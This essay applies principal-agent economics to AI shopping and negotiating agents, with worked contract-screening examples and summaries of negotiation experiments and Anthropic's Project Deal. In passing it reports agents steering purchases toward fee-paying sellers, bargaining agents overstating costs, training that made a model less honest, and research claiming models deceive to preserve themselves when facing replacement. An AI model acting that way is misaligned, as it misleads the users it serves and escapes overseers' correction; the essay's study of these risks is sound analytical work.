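# Principal-agent problems when an algorithm makes commercial decisions with private information

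## The parties to an algorithm's commercial decision and what each of them knows

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ from the principal's and who knows things the principal does not. Economists developed the theory with landlords and tenants, investors and brokers, and governments and utilities in mind. It now also applies to algorithms that buy, sell and negotiate for people and firms. The algorithm, or the company running it, can have information about which prices were on offer, who pays whom and how thoroughly the algorithm searched, while the customer mostly sees a receipt.

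Suppose a woman in Chicago asks Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, for a cordless vacuum cleaner under $250. Muse looks through several shops, picks one and pays $229 to a seller on an online marketplace. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October 2026 that people used Muse for shopping more than for anything else and that the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

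The woman is the user, who pays for the vacuum cleaner and has to live with it. Meta is the operator, the company that runs the agent and pays its computing costs. Muse is free for consumers unless they want heavier use or a more advanced model, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Any such agent runs on a language model. The company that trained the model is the model developer, which may also be the operator. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish providers that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from providers like Sierra and Decagon that adapt other companies' models to a particular use. The marketplace decides how listings appear and whether agents may shop there. The seller is the counterparty, and only the seller knows the lowest price it would have accepted.

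The seller may have an agent too. Shahidi and colleagues use "principal" for any consumer or business that deploys an AI agent, so when a shopping agent talks to a store's sales agent, there is a principal on each side. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a technical standard for such exchanges.

The user may not be the only principal on her own side. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers who can shape an agent's aims without the user noticing. A marketplace's own shopping agent has better access to the store's data than one the user brings along, but the marketplace also has more opportunity for steering, which means moving the purchase towards an option that serves someone else's interest better than the user's.

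The user holds some of the private information. She knows at least roughly what she wants, and the agent has to infer it from a few sentences. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the agent needs to know little beyond how the owner weighs speed against price, with buying one, where dozens of things matter and many of them go unsaid. So if an agent chooses a disappointing vacuum cleaner, that is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because the user may have forgotten to mention that her home has stairs.

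### How far consumers have handed over their shopping

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, opened in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. In the first week Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits. By September 22 Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store, although the retail analyst Neil Saunders, quoted by CBS News in *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026), would not call it a tipping point. Six weeks after the launch, more than 10 million people had set it up and a quarter of them were using it daily. According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026), Meta promised at launch to keep users' conversations with the agent away from its advertising business. That promise rules out one way of earning money from what shoppers say they want, but a fee on completed sales is another.

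OpenAI's competing agents, called dots, also work through accounts that the user connects. They launched in September for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced their worldwide extension to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a recently bought television is selling for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees. Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026) that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Ortiz that the first release was small partly because the feature needs so much computing. An operator that has to supply that computing saves money whenever its agent does less.

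Dots pay with ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to Pro subscribers in the US in November and to Plus subscribers there in December. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom already research purchases with it. For now, the user approves every purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan, and OpenAI takes no cut. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company expects users to eventually hand over purchases completely, within limits on spending, category or period.

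Requiring the user's approval protects against an agent buying the wrong thing, but it does less to address the agent's private information. Before approving, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and the system records what she allowed. To judge whether $229 was a good price, she would also need to know about the offers the agent passed over.

Companies are still mainly planning for full delegation, in which no human reviews the individual purchase. Amazon stops outside AI agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026).

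### The principal-agent model

The theory used here follows Laffont and Martimort's *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), the draft of a textbook they published the next year. In their account, a principal-agent problem requires both conflicting objectives and private information. If the agent shared the principal's objectives, the only remaining problem would be communicating information efficiently. If their objectives conflicted but the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that dictated every action and punished any departure.

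In the basic setting, the principal makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent accepts or refuses, and a court enforces any agreement. The contract can depend only on what the court can verify, which in the simplest case is the quantity delivered and the payment made. Three kinds of obstacle can then keep the principal from getting the outcome it wants.

With hidden information, the agent knows something relevant, such as its own cost of doing the job, before the principal offers a contract. Economists call the hidden fact the agent's type and the resulting problem adverse selection. The agent first learns its type, then the principal offers a contract, which the agent accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the parties carry out the contract.

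In hidden action, or moral hazard, the agent accepts the contract and then does something the principal cannot see, and luck also affects the result. Without luck, the outcome would reveal the agent's effort exactly, and the principal could pay for the outcome. With luck, an agent could find a price of $229 through an exhaustive search in a bad week or a single query in a good one.

Under nonverifiability, the principal and agent both learn the relevant fact but cannot prove it to a court. This is the mildest obstacle. Laffont and Martimort show that it need not cause any loss by itself, provided the court is honest and the parties plan ahead. For example, they can agree beforehand on a menu of quantities and payments from which the agent chooses once both have learned the fact.

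A workable contract must satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by telling the truth, or taking the action the principal wants, as by doing anything else.

The benchmark for all later comparisons, the first best, is what happens when the principal sees everything. Suppose a firm uses an agent to source boxes of paper, and q boxes are worth 20q − q²/2 dollars to it, so that one more box is worth about 20 − q dollars. The agent's cost is either $6 or $10 a box. A firm that can see the cost buys until the next box is worth just what it costs:

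| Agent's cost per box | Boxes bought | Value to the firm | Payment to the agent | Firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 14 | $182 | $84 | $98 |
| $10 | 10 | $150 | $100 | $50 |

Each payment exactly covers the agent's cost, so the participation constraint holds with equality, and the firm does as well as if it had done the sourcing itself at the same cost. Delegation also adds no cost when a court can verify the agent's effort, because the principal pays the agent just enough to cover the effort and has the court penalise any shortfall.

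If the principal can't see the agent's cost and keeps the same two offers, an agent with a cost of $6 a box can accept the offer meant for the other type, collect $100 for boxes that cost it $60, and keep $40. This violates the incentive constraint. To satisfy it, the principal must pay the agent an information rent, which is a payment above its cost.

Several of these assumptions don't fit the woman in Chicago well. Meta wrote the contract, and she could only accept or refuse it. She also doesn't pay Meta for an ordinary purchase, so she has no payment to vary. The model better fits a firm inviting offers from operators of purchasing agents, or a regulator setting terms on behalf of many users. Laffont and Martimort also assume that the principal knows the odds of each type, which is optimistic for products a few months old. The model also depends on the court more than it appears to. Nobody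 pays a penalty in its solution, but only because the threat of one is credible, and few people would sue over a vacuum cleaner.

### Prices, counterparties and the agent's own objective

Much of the information gap comes from how the software works. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons for it. An agent acts on a limited window of text that whoever delegated the task does not see, its behaviour depends on model parameters that nobody can readily interpret, and any reasoning it shows is typically an explanation produced after the fact. The paper is mainly about AI systems that delegate to other AI systems, which suggests the gap can arise more than once in a single purchase if a shopping agent sends out sub-agents to check individual shops.

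For commercial decisions it helps to sort what the agent knows by subject, because different subjects create different obstacles.

Prices are the simplest case. If the operator already knows what the product costs to source, for instance through a supply agreement, that cost is hidden information, as in the paper example. If the agent can learn prices only by searching, how long it searched is a hidden action. An outsider can easily confuse the two, because a high price could result from an expensive market or from too little searching.

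The private facts about counterparties are their identities and who pays whom. A fee agreement between the operator and a seller normally exists before the user types her request, so it is hidden information. What the agent does because of the fee, such as leaving a cheaper shop off the shortlist, is hidden action. Disclosing the fee would reveal the agreement, but the user still could not see how it affected the agent's actions.

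The agent's own objective is formally another type, fixed before the user delegates and hidden from her, but unlike the other types it may be known to no party. The standard remedy for hidden information is to offer a menu of contracts and let the informed party pick, which requires that some party be informed. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that although training optimises these systems, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They compare the reward a developer specifies in training to an incomplete contract, because it cannot cover every case and the system's behaviour in the gaps may surprise even the developer. If so, the operator may not know its own agent's type. The objective can also be nonverifiable. After fifty purchases, a user and an operator could both notice that the agent favours one brand and still be unable to prove to a court what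 objective it was pursuing.

### Whether software can have an interest

One objection to applying incentive theory to an algorithm is that the theory assumes parties who want things, which software does not. Shahidi and colleagues themselves note that AI agents get no utility from being paid. A program does not turn down a job because the fee is too low, so a participation constraint for a program seems meaningless, and there is no point in fining it.

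The easiest reply is that the operator is the interested party. Meta wants revenue, pays for computing and could withdraw the free service if it lost too much money, so both constraints apply to it in the ordinary way. Meta uses the software to carry out its side of the bargain. On this reading the objection is correct and harmless. This reading is probably right for fees, computing costs and legal penalties. It is weaker for individual purchases, because the operator does not choose each one. It trains or configures a system that then makes millions of purchases, and the operator's financial interest is a poor guide to the ones it would not have endorsed.

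A second reply to the objection is that economics has never needed agents to have wants. If an agent's choices are consistent enough (for instance, it does not pick A over B, B over C and then C over A), economists can represent them as if they maximised some function, whatever happens inside the agent. Laffont and Martimort similarly describe incentive constraints as restrictions on an agent's choices, much like the revealed-preference arguments in consumer theory. In this reply, an agent's "objective" is a summary of its behaviour.

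The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems choose consistently enough to be treated as maximising an objective. Hadfield and Koh cite five studies in which language models behaved much like maximisers of expected utility. They also cite work disputing that the models have stable preferences, and they think it is too early to treat AI agents as if they were human. The studies are of models from 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about the agents people shop with now. Even a consistent system could have an unwelcome objective. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that developers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Although nobody had specified such behaviour, it then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

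Rauba and colleagues go further and argue that models can acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people to pursue them. Their evidence includes simulated settings in which a model learns that its developers are about to replace it. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but those settings are very different from commercial decisions about products like vacuum cleaners. Very little in the economics of delegation depends on whether models have such goals, because a system with a fixed and slightly wrong idea of what the user values causes the same kind of loss. Such a system also does not respond to money, so delegation without payment needs separate treatment.

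The most cautious reading attributes no objective to the algorithm. Rauba and colleagues define an agent as a learned decision rule that turns inputs into outputs, and one can study such a rule by changing an input and recording what happens. For example, a researcher can show the agent the same vacuum cleaners a few hundred times, randomly vary which listing comes first or which seller pays a fee, and count how often its choice changes. The results hold whether or not the agent has an objective, but they cover only the situations tested. Predicting what an operator will do once a new contract or law changes its profits also requires considering the operator's interests.

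The readings can lead to different conclusions about a single case. Suppose that test showed the agent choosing fee-paying sellers more often than their prices and quality would justify. The measurement would be valid whatever caused the bias. If the pattern held across products, one could also describe the agent as if it put some weight on fees. Neither would establish whether the operator had added that weight on purpose, had let it develop in training and left it alone because it was profitable, or was unaware of it. Those possibilities call for different remedies, and the purchases alone may not be enough to distinguish them.

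## Hidden prices and the cost of getting the truth from the agent

In the earlier paper example, an agent that could source a box for $6 could accept the contract meant for an agent with a cost of $10 and keep $40. A firm can make honesty the better choice by paying the low-cost agent more. It can also buy less under the high-cost contract, which reduces the gain from choosing it dishonestly. Laffont and Martimort work out the cheapest way to combine the two.

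In a simple example, a firm wants to buy packs of printer paper. It values q packs at S(q) = 10q − q²/2 dollars, so one more pack is worth about S′(q) = 10 − q dollars. Its agent is a sourcing service whose cost is either $2 or $4 a pack. The agent knows its own cost, but the firm knows only that the cost is low with probability v = 1/2.

If the firm could see the cost, it would pay exactly that amount. It would buy 8 packs if they cost $2 each, making a profit of $32, and 6 packs if they cost $4 each, making a profit of $18. Its expected profit in this first-best case is $25.

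### Which constraints bind

The firm offers a menu of two contracts. A low-cost agent is supposed to choose q₁ packs for a total payment of t₁, and a high-cost agent q₂ packs for t₂. With c₁ and c₂ as the two costs per pack, the menu has to satisfy four conditions:

- Participation, low cost: t₁ − c₁q₁ ≥ 0
- Participation, high cost: t₂ − c₂q₂ ≥ 0
- Incentive, low cost: t₁ − c₁q₁ ≥ t₂ − c₁q₂
- Incentive, high cost: t₂ − c₂q₂ ≥ t₁ − c₂q₁

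A low-cost agent that takes the high-cost contract receives t₂ and spends only c₁q₂. Its profit is what a high-cost agent would earn, t₂ − c₂q₂, plus (c₂ − c₁)q₂. Since the high-cost agent must earn at least zero, the low-cost agent can always get at least (c₂ − c₁)q₂, so its own participation constraint holds automatically.

The high-cost agent's incentive constraint can also be dropped. Adding the two incentive constraints gives (c₂ − c₁)(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0, so the principal must buy at least as much from the low-cost agent as from the high-cost one. Under the payments derived below, a high-cost agent that took the low-cost contract would lose (c₂ − c₁)(q₁ − q₂), so it has no reason to take it.

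What remains is the high-cost agent's participation constraint and the low-cost agent's incentive constraint. Both hold with equality, because otherwise the firm could trim a payment without changing any agent's choice. The payments are then:

t₂ = c₂q₂

t₁ = c₁q₁ + (c₂ − c₁)q₂

The last term is the low-cost agent's information rent. It equals the cost gap times the quantity in the high-cost agent's contract, because the low-cost agent could take that contract instead. If the firm keeps the first-best quantities of 8 and 6, the rent is $2 × 6 = $12. The firm pays it half the time, so its expected profit drops from $25 to $19.

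### Trading efficiency for a lower rent

The rent depends on q₂ but not on q₁, so the firm has a reason to buy less from the high-cost agent but no reason to change how much it buys from the low-cost one.

Suppose the firm cuts the high-cost quantity from 6 packs to 5. The sixth pack was worth $4.50 and cost $4, so the firm gives up 50 cents whenever the cost is high. But the rent falls by $2 whenever the cost is low. The two cases are equally likely, so the firm gains 75 cents on average. Going from 5 to 4 loses $1.50 when the cost is high and saves $2 when it is low, so it is also worth doing. Going from 4 to 3 would lose $2.50 to save $2, so the firm stops at 4.

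The general version treats quantity as continuous. The firm chooses q₁ and q₂ to maximise

v[S(q₁) − c₁q₁ − (c₂ − c₁)q₂] + (1 − v)[S(q₂) − c₂q₂].

For the low-cost agent this gives S′(q₁) = c₁, the same as in the first best. For the high-cost agent, the gain from one more pack has to equal the extra rent it creates, (1 − v)(S′(q₂) − c₂) = v(c₂ − c₁), or

S′(q₂) = c₂ + [v/(1 − v)](c₂ − c₁).

In the example this is 10 − q₂ = 4 + 2, so q₂ = 4. The rent is $8 and the firm's expected profit is $20.

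| Policy | Low-cost agent | High-cost agent | Rent if cost is low | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sees the cost | 8 packs for $16 | 6 packs for $24 | $0 | $25 |
| Hidden cost, same quantities | 8 packs for $28 | 6 packs for $24 | $12 | $19 |
| Hidden cost, best menu | 8 packs for $24 | 4 packs for $16 | $8 | $20 |
| Deal only with the low-cost agent | 8 packs for $16 | none | $0 | $16 |

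Compared with the first best, the firm loses $5. The agent gets $4 of that as expected rent. The other $1 is wasted because, when the cost is high, the firm doesn't buy two packs that are worth more than they cost.

The right-hand side of the rule is sometimes called a virtual cost. The firm should treat a high-cost pack as if it cost $6, with $4 for sourcing it and $2 for the rent it creates. Laffont and Martimort point out that the waste doesn't by itself justify government intervention, since a regulator that also can't see the cost would face the same constraints. A regulator might still choose differently because it cares about the agent's profit. If it counted each dollar of that profit as worth 50 cents, the $2 would shrink to $1 and the regulator would buy 5 packs.

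### When to drop the high-cost agent

If the firm refuses to deal at the high cost, the low-cost agent cannot gain by claiming to have the high cost, so it earns no rent. In the example, refusing yields the firm $16 instead of $20, but it becomes the better choice once the low cost is likely enough. The rule gives q₂ = 6 − 2v/(1 − v), which reaches zero at v = 3/4. Beyond that point, the firm does best to offer only $16 for 8 packs and sometimes go without paper. Laffont and Martimort show that a fixed cost of serving the firm, or a good outside option for the agent, makes this shutdown more likely.

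Market data can help the firm choose its offer. Suppose it first checks a public price index that identifies the true cost two times out of three. When the index indicates a low cost, the firm raises v to 2/3 and cuts the high-cost quantity to 2 packs. When the index indicates a high cost, the firm lowers v to 1/3 and raises that quantity to 5 packs. Its expected profit rises only from $20 to $20.50, even though the index is fairly informative, because the firm still has to pay rent whichever cost the index indicates.

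### The revelation principle

The revelation principle implies that the firm cannot beat a two-line menu by using a more elaborate procedure, such as interviewing the agent, haggling over several rounds or offering twenty contracts. Any outcome the firm can reach with such a procedure, it can also reach by asking the agent for its type and committing in advance to a quantity and payment for each answer, chosen so that the agent does best by answering truthfully.

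The proof starts with any procedure the firm might use and the best strategy for each type of agent in it. The firm can replace that procedure with a machine that asks for the agent's type and plays that type's best strategy on its behalf. An agent that lied would get the outcome of another type's strategy, which it could have used in the original procedure but chose not to, so it gains nothing by lying. With two types, the firm therefore never needs more than two contracts.

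An agent's choice can reveal its cost without the agent having to state it. *Theory of incentives* (Bourlès, 2023) gives the example of a wine seller who offers a cheap bottle and an expensive one to customers with different tastes. The bottle each customer chooses shows whether they are frugal or sophisticated. Likewise, an agent that picks 4 packs for $16 reveals that its cost is $4.

The principle does not imply that agents are honest, and the firm pays the $8 rent to get the truth from them. It also assumes that the agent works out its best response. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports a small test of this assumption with two Llama models, in a mechanism where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One model bid exactly its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. Both reached the efficient outcome every time, so the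 errors were harmless in that setting. But the second model would have misled a firm that wanted to learn the agent's true value from its bid.

### Whether AI agents behave as the model predicts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the closest experimental counterpart to the two-type model. It reports 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a quantity and a total payment. The roles are reversed, so the buyer knows whether demand for the product averages 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only the probability of each. A high-demand buyer gains by passing as a low-demand one, just as a low-cost sourcing agent gains by passing as a high-cost one.

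In equilibrium, a seller that moves first screens buyers with an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer rejects. The AI sellers instead opened at 60.5 units on average, which is almost exactly midway between 40 and 80 and suits neither type. They captured 95.4% of the available gains by haggling, but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

The buyers responded to the temptation in the right direction, but weakly. Liang and Xu classified the reasoning behind each turn and found high-demand buyers imitating low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8%, against 1.3% in the other direction. High-demand buyers also ended up with quantities 7.1% below the first best, although the screening model predicts no distortion for them. The buyers imitated least when they were impatient, which is when they would imitate most in equilibrium. The models'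 reasoning therefore seems to have reflected what there was to hide, but not when hiding it was profitable. Newer models have since overtaken the best ones tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and I would not expect the exact rates to carry over.

Evidence that the informed side earns an information rent is harder to find. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five off-the-shelf models in bargaining over groceries. In some trials, one side knew both parties' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will get most of the gains, but with every model the less-informed side did. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 58% to 70% of the gains, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller took 62% to 68%.

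The informed agents did try to mislead, for example by overstating their costs. But they also opened with softer offers and conceded more, as if knowing that a deal was possible made them keen to close it. Because the uninformed agents didn't know their opponent's true limit, they opened beyond it in about two thirds of trials, which worked as a tough bargaining position. No principal offered a menu in these trials, so the results don't refute the screening model, but they suggest that an AI agent with private information won't necessarily profit from it.

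Removing the secrecy does not necessarily help either. In the paper example, making the cost visible raises the firm's profit from $20 to $25, but only because the firm makes a single final offer. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price. When the agents knew only how the others ranked, markets of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, the share fell to 64.1%, because they used the information to demand better terms and profitable trades failed. The effect varied by model and task. In a bartering game, knowing exact values raised the gains of GPT-6 Luna agents from 68.9% to 79.0%.

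### Signing before the agent knows the price

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its cost before the firm makes an offer. Bourlès notes that it is often more realistic to assume the agent learns the cost of a task after signing the contract. A purchasing agent, for example, usually gets its instructions before it looks up prices.

The result is very different if the firm and the agent sign while both consider the two costs equally likely, and the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit. The firm can then order the first-best quantities, paying $22 for 8 packs if the cost is low and $18 for 6 if it is high. The agent gains $22 − $16 = $6 if the cost is low and loses $24 − $18 = $6 if it is high. A low-cost agent that claimed a high cost would receive $18 for packs costing it $12, also a gain of $6, so it gains nothing extra by lying. The agent breaks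 even on average, and the firm nets $26 or $24, for an expected profit of $25.

The agent must still earn $12 more in the good case than in the bad one, or it would lie. But the firm no longer has to ensure that the agent breaks even in the bad case. It can let the agent lose money in the bad case and make money in the good one, so that the agent's rent averages zero.

Another contract achieves the same result and is easier to describe. The firm pays the agent the full value S(q) of whatever it delivers, minus a fixed fee of $25. The agent then bears the full cost and receives the full benefit of each extra pack, so it chooses 8 or 6 packs without being told to. It gains $7 or loses $7, and the firm gets $25 either way. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, discusses the same arrangement for hidden effort, where economists call it selling the firm to the agent. He thinks it is often unrealistic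 because the agent might face enormous losses on a large project.

Limited liability is one reason it fails. If the agent can walk away after discovering a high cost, it will never accept the $6 loss. The firm must then guarantee the agent a payoff of at least zero in both cases, which brings back the original menu and the profit of $20. If the agent posts a deposit that the firm can keep, each dollar up to $4 adds a dollar to the firm's expected profit. A $4 deposit raises that profit to $24, and the full $6 is needed to reach $25.

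Risk aversion is the other reason, because an agent that dislikes risk demands compensation for the gamble, and the firm can reduce the gamble by buying less when the cost is high. If the agent would pay about $1.70 to avoid a coin flip for $6, Laffont and Martimort's condition for this case implies that the firm buys about 5.1 packs when the cost is high and earns about $23.55. As risk aversion increases without limit, the agent comes to care only about the worst case, and the contract converges to the one that yields $20.

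For a large operator, risk aversion is probably a less serious problem than limited liability. Small gains and losses can average out over millions of purchases, unless a general rise in prices affects all of them at once. Limited liability depends on what the operator has agreed to and what a court would enforce, and handling more purchases doesn't improve either.

A firm also can't rely as much on AI software to accept a job before the software has learned the price. A human buyer might need days to find out what paper costs, but an AI agent may be able to check first. If the firm requests a new quote for every order, the agent can look up the price and accept only the profitable orders, which puts the firm back in the $20 case. A contract that covers a year of orders, signed before those prices exist, makes this harder.

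In theory, evidence that arrives after delivery can substitute for early signing. Suppose that once the order is complete, a court can verify the price index described earlier, which is right two times out of three. The firm can buy 6 packs from an agent that reports a high cost, cover that cost, and then add $12 if the index agrees with the report or deduct $24 if it doesn't. An honest high-cost agent breaks even on average and a lying agent gains nothing, so the firm earns $25 even though the agent knew its cost from the start. But the honest high-cost agent loses $24 a third of the time, which makes this scheme even more vulnerable to limited liability. Auditing the agent's cost report is a different remedy, with its own penalties and costs.

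### Which assumptions a commercial AI service meets

In the model, the principal writes the contract. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) applies this to language models, where the user designs the payment scheme and the provider responds by choosing which model to run. This assumption is plausible for a company like Walmart, which according to Liang and Xu uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. But for consumers, the operator writes the terms. It is then in the position of Bourlès's wine seller, who makes the cheap bottle worse than it should be so that customers with expensive tastes won't settle for it. A provider deciding what to leave out of its cheapest plan has much the same problem.

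Committing to the contract is harder than it looks. Once the agent has chosen 4 packs for $16, the firm knows the cost is $4, and both sides could gain from trading two more packs. If the agent expects the firm to give in, a low-cost agent can pretend to have the high cost and expect to trade 6 packs instead of 4. The $8 rent is then no longer enough to make it reveal its true cost. Laffont and Martimort observe that the problem disappears in a one-off deal if the agent picks the quantity itself and delivers at once, because there is nothing left to renegotiate. An automated ordering system could work this way. Repeat business is more difficult, because if an agent reveals a low cost today, the firm may use that information against it next month.

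The firm also has to know v, though a moderate mistake costs it little. If v is really 1/4 but the firm believes it is 1/2, the firm earns $18 instead of $18.67. If it believes v is 3/4, it drops the high-cost agent and earns only $8. So a firm with poor information about prices should be especially wary of shutdown. Carroll describes such models as toys for developing concepts, and doubts the value of calculating exact contracts from them when nobody can describe the real environment precisely enough.

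A firm that doesn't know the odds can use a cruder rule and pay the supplier a fixed share of what the goods are worth to the firm. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) shows that if a buyer's demand rises by 2% when the price falls by 1%, paying half guarantees the buyer at least half of the first-best gains, whatever the supplier's costs. The best possible guarantee falls towards 37% as demand becomes more sensitive to price. These exact guarantees don't apply to the paper example, where this sensitivity changes with the quantity. In that example, paying half the value of each order yields an expected profit of $15, compared with $20 from the best menu. The $5 loss is reasonable given that the firm doesn't need to know v or either cost, though it still has to know what paper is worth to it.

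The participation constraint assumes that an agent turns down deals that lose money. Liang and Xu told their agents to do this, and the strongest models almost always complied. When strong models from different companies negotiated with each other, three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. In the weakest group, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, and nearly all of these involved two older models that do not reason before answering. An automatic profit check before signing would catch such errors.

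Finally, payments have to influence whoever decides what to report. The model applies fairly directly if the operator sets the pricing policy and the software only carries it out, because the operator cares about payments. If a language model decides for itself what cost to quote, the grocery experiments suggest that it may give away much of its advantage, but training could change that. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit as an informed buyer, the price moved in its favour by about 45% of the available gains, and its messages became less honest even though the training had not rewarded deception. An operator that earns more when its agent bargains harder has a clear reason to train it the same way. If no payment affects the agent's choices, a menu of payments achieves nothing, and the principal has to restrict what the agent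 may do instead.

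## Choosing among agents whose quality cannot be seen

The firm buying printer paper already had an agent and only lacked information about its costs. For someone still choosing an agent, the hidden type is the agent's ability, because some agents are much better at the job than others but their advertisements look alike.

George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* showed how this can ruin a market, using the example of used cars. A "lemon" is an American term for a car with hidden defects. The argument also applies to bargaining agents. Suppose a strong agent is worth $20 a job to a user and costs its operator $16 to run, while a weak one is worth $10 and costs $5. Half of the agents on offer are strong.

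If users could tell the agents apart, they would buy both kinds, since each is worth more than it costs. If they can't, they will pay at most $15, the average value of an agent. At that price the operator of a strong agent loses $1 a job and withdraws it, so the $4 gain from each strong agent is lost. Users then realise that every agent still on sale is weak, and the price falls to $10 at most.

The collapse depends on the proportion of strong agents. If 70% of the agents were strong, users would pay up to $17 and both kinds could stay in the market. But a strong agent would then earn its operator $1 a job and a weak one $12, so operators would have little incentive to build strong agents.

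Software also differs from used cars in that an operator can run as many copies as it likes. In this example, that makes the collapse harmless. A weak agent produces a gain of $5 a job and a strong one only $4, so the total gain rises if copies of the weak agent take over all the work. But users with more at stake are harmed. Suppose weak agents multiply until they make up nine tenths of the market. A firm that values a strong agent at $30 will then pay only $12 for an agent picked at random. No operator of a strong agent will sell at that price, so the firm gains at most $5 when it could have gained $14.

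### Signals, track records and trials

The operator of a strong agent would like to prove that the agent is strong. Economists call a costly action that reveals quality a signal, a term from Michael Spence's work on education and hiring in the 1970s. Suppose agents with the signal sell for $20 and agents without it for $10. A strong operator makes $4 before paying for the signal, so the signal can't cost it more than that. A weak operator could charge $10 more with the signal, so the signal has to cost that operator at least $10 to deter it. An advertising campaign that costs both operators the same amount can't meet both conditions.

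A guarantee can distinguish strong agents from weak ones if operators of weak agents gain nothing by copying it. Suppose strong agents fail at one job in ten and weak agents at half, and an operator promises $25 for every failure. A user of a strong agent would get back $2.50 on average, so the operator can charge $22.50 and still earn $4 after other costs. A weak operator that copied the offer would pay out $12.50 on average and keep $5 after other costs, which is no more than it could earn honestly. An ordinary money-back guarantee would be slightly too small, because it would pay only about $22 per failure. The operator must also be able to afford the payments, and a court must be able to recognise the failure. A court could recognise that an agent booked the wrong flight, but probably not that it paid $20 more than a better agent would have.

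Operators can also point to test scores. An operator pays for a test once and spreads the cost over millions of jobs, so the expense hardly matters, and the score is a useful signal only if a weak agent can't pass. The test also has to measure the right skill. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the smallest and least capable of three models came closest to the efficient outcome. The paper treats this result cautiously, since its design did not isolate the effect of size, and market efficiency is different from a good deal for one's own user. Still, the result is a reason not to infer bargaining skill from a model's general ranking.

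Users can judge an agent by its track record without any deliberate signal from its operator. With the failure rates above, one success raises the probability that an agent is strong from 50% to 64%. The agent is then worth $16.43 to a user, just enough to cover a strong operator's cost. One failure lowers the probability to 17%. A strong operator could therefore accept $15 for its first job, lose $1, and expect to recover the loss by the third. Weak operators would accept the same introductory price, so users cannot tell from the offer which agents are strong and have to learn from the results.

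Reputation can guide the choice of an agent only if later users can see the results of earlier jobs, the agent stays the same between jobs, and an operator cannot escape a bad record by registering under a new name. AI may help prevent such re-registration, since Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make identity verification cheaper. Users who test an agent in a trial period do not need other people's reports, but one user's trial contains few jobs, and luck can easily hide a difference in quality.

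### Project Deal

All of these remedies assume that somebody can eventually recognise a good result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the most direct test of whether users can. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office who had belongings to sell and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the office messaging system, without consulting anyone.

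Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know about the random assignment, and they learned which market counted only after a final survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

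The stronger model got better terms on both sides of a sale. Comparing the same items across markets, Anthropic estimated these effects:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

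These differences are substantial, since the median item sold for $12 and the average was $20.05. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

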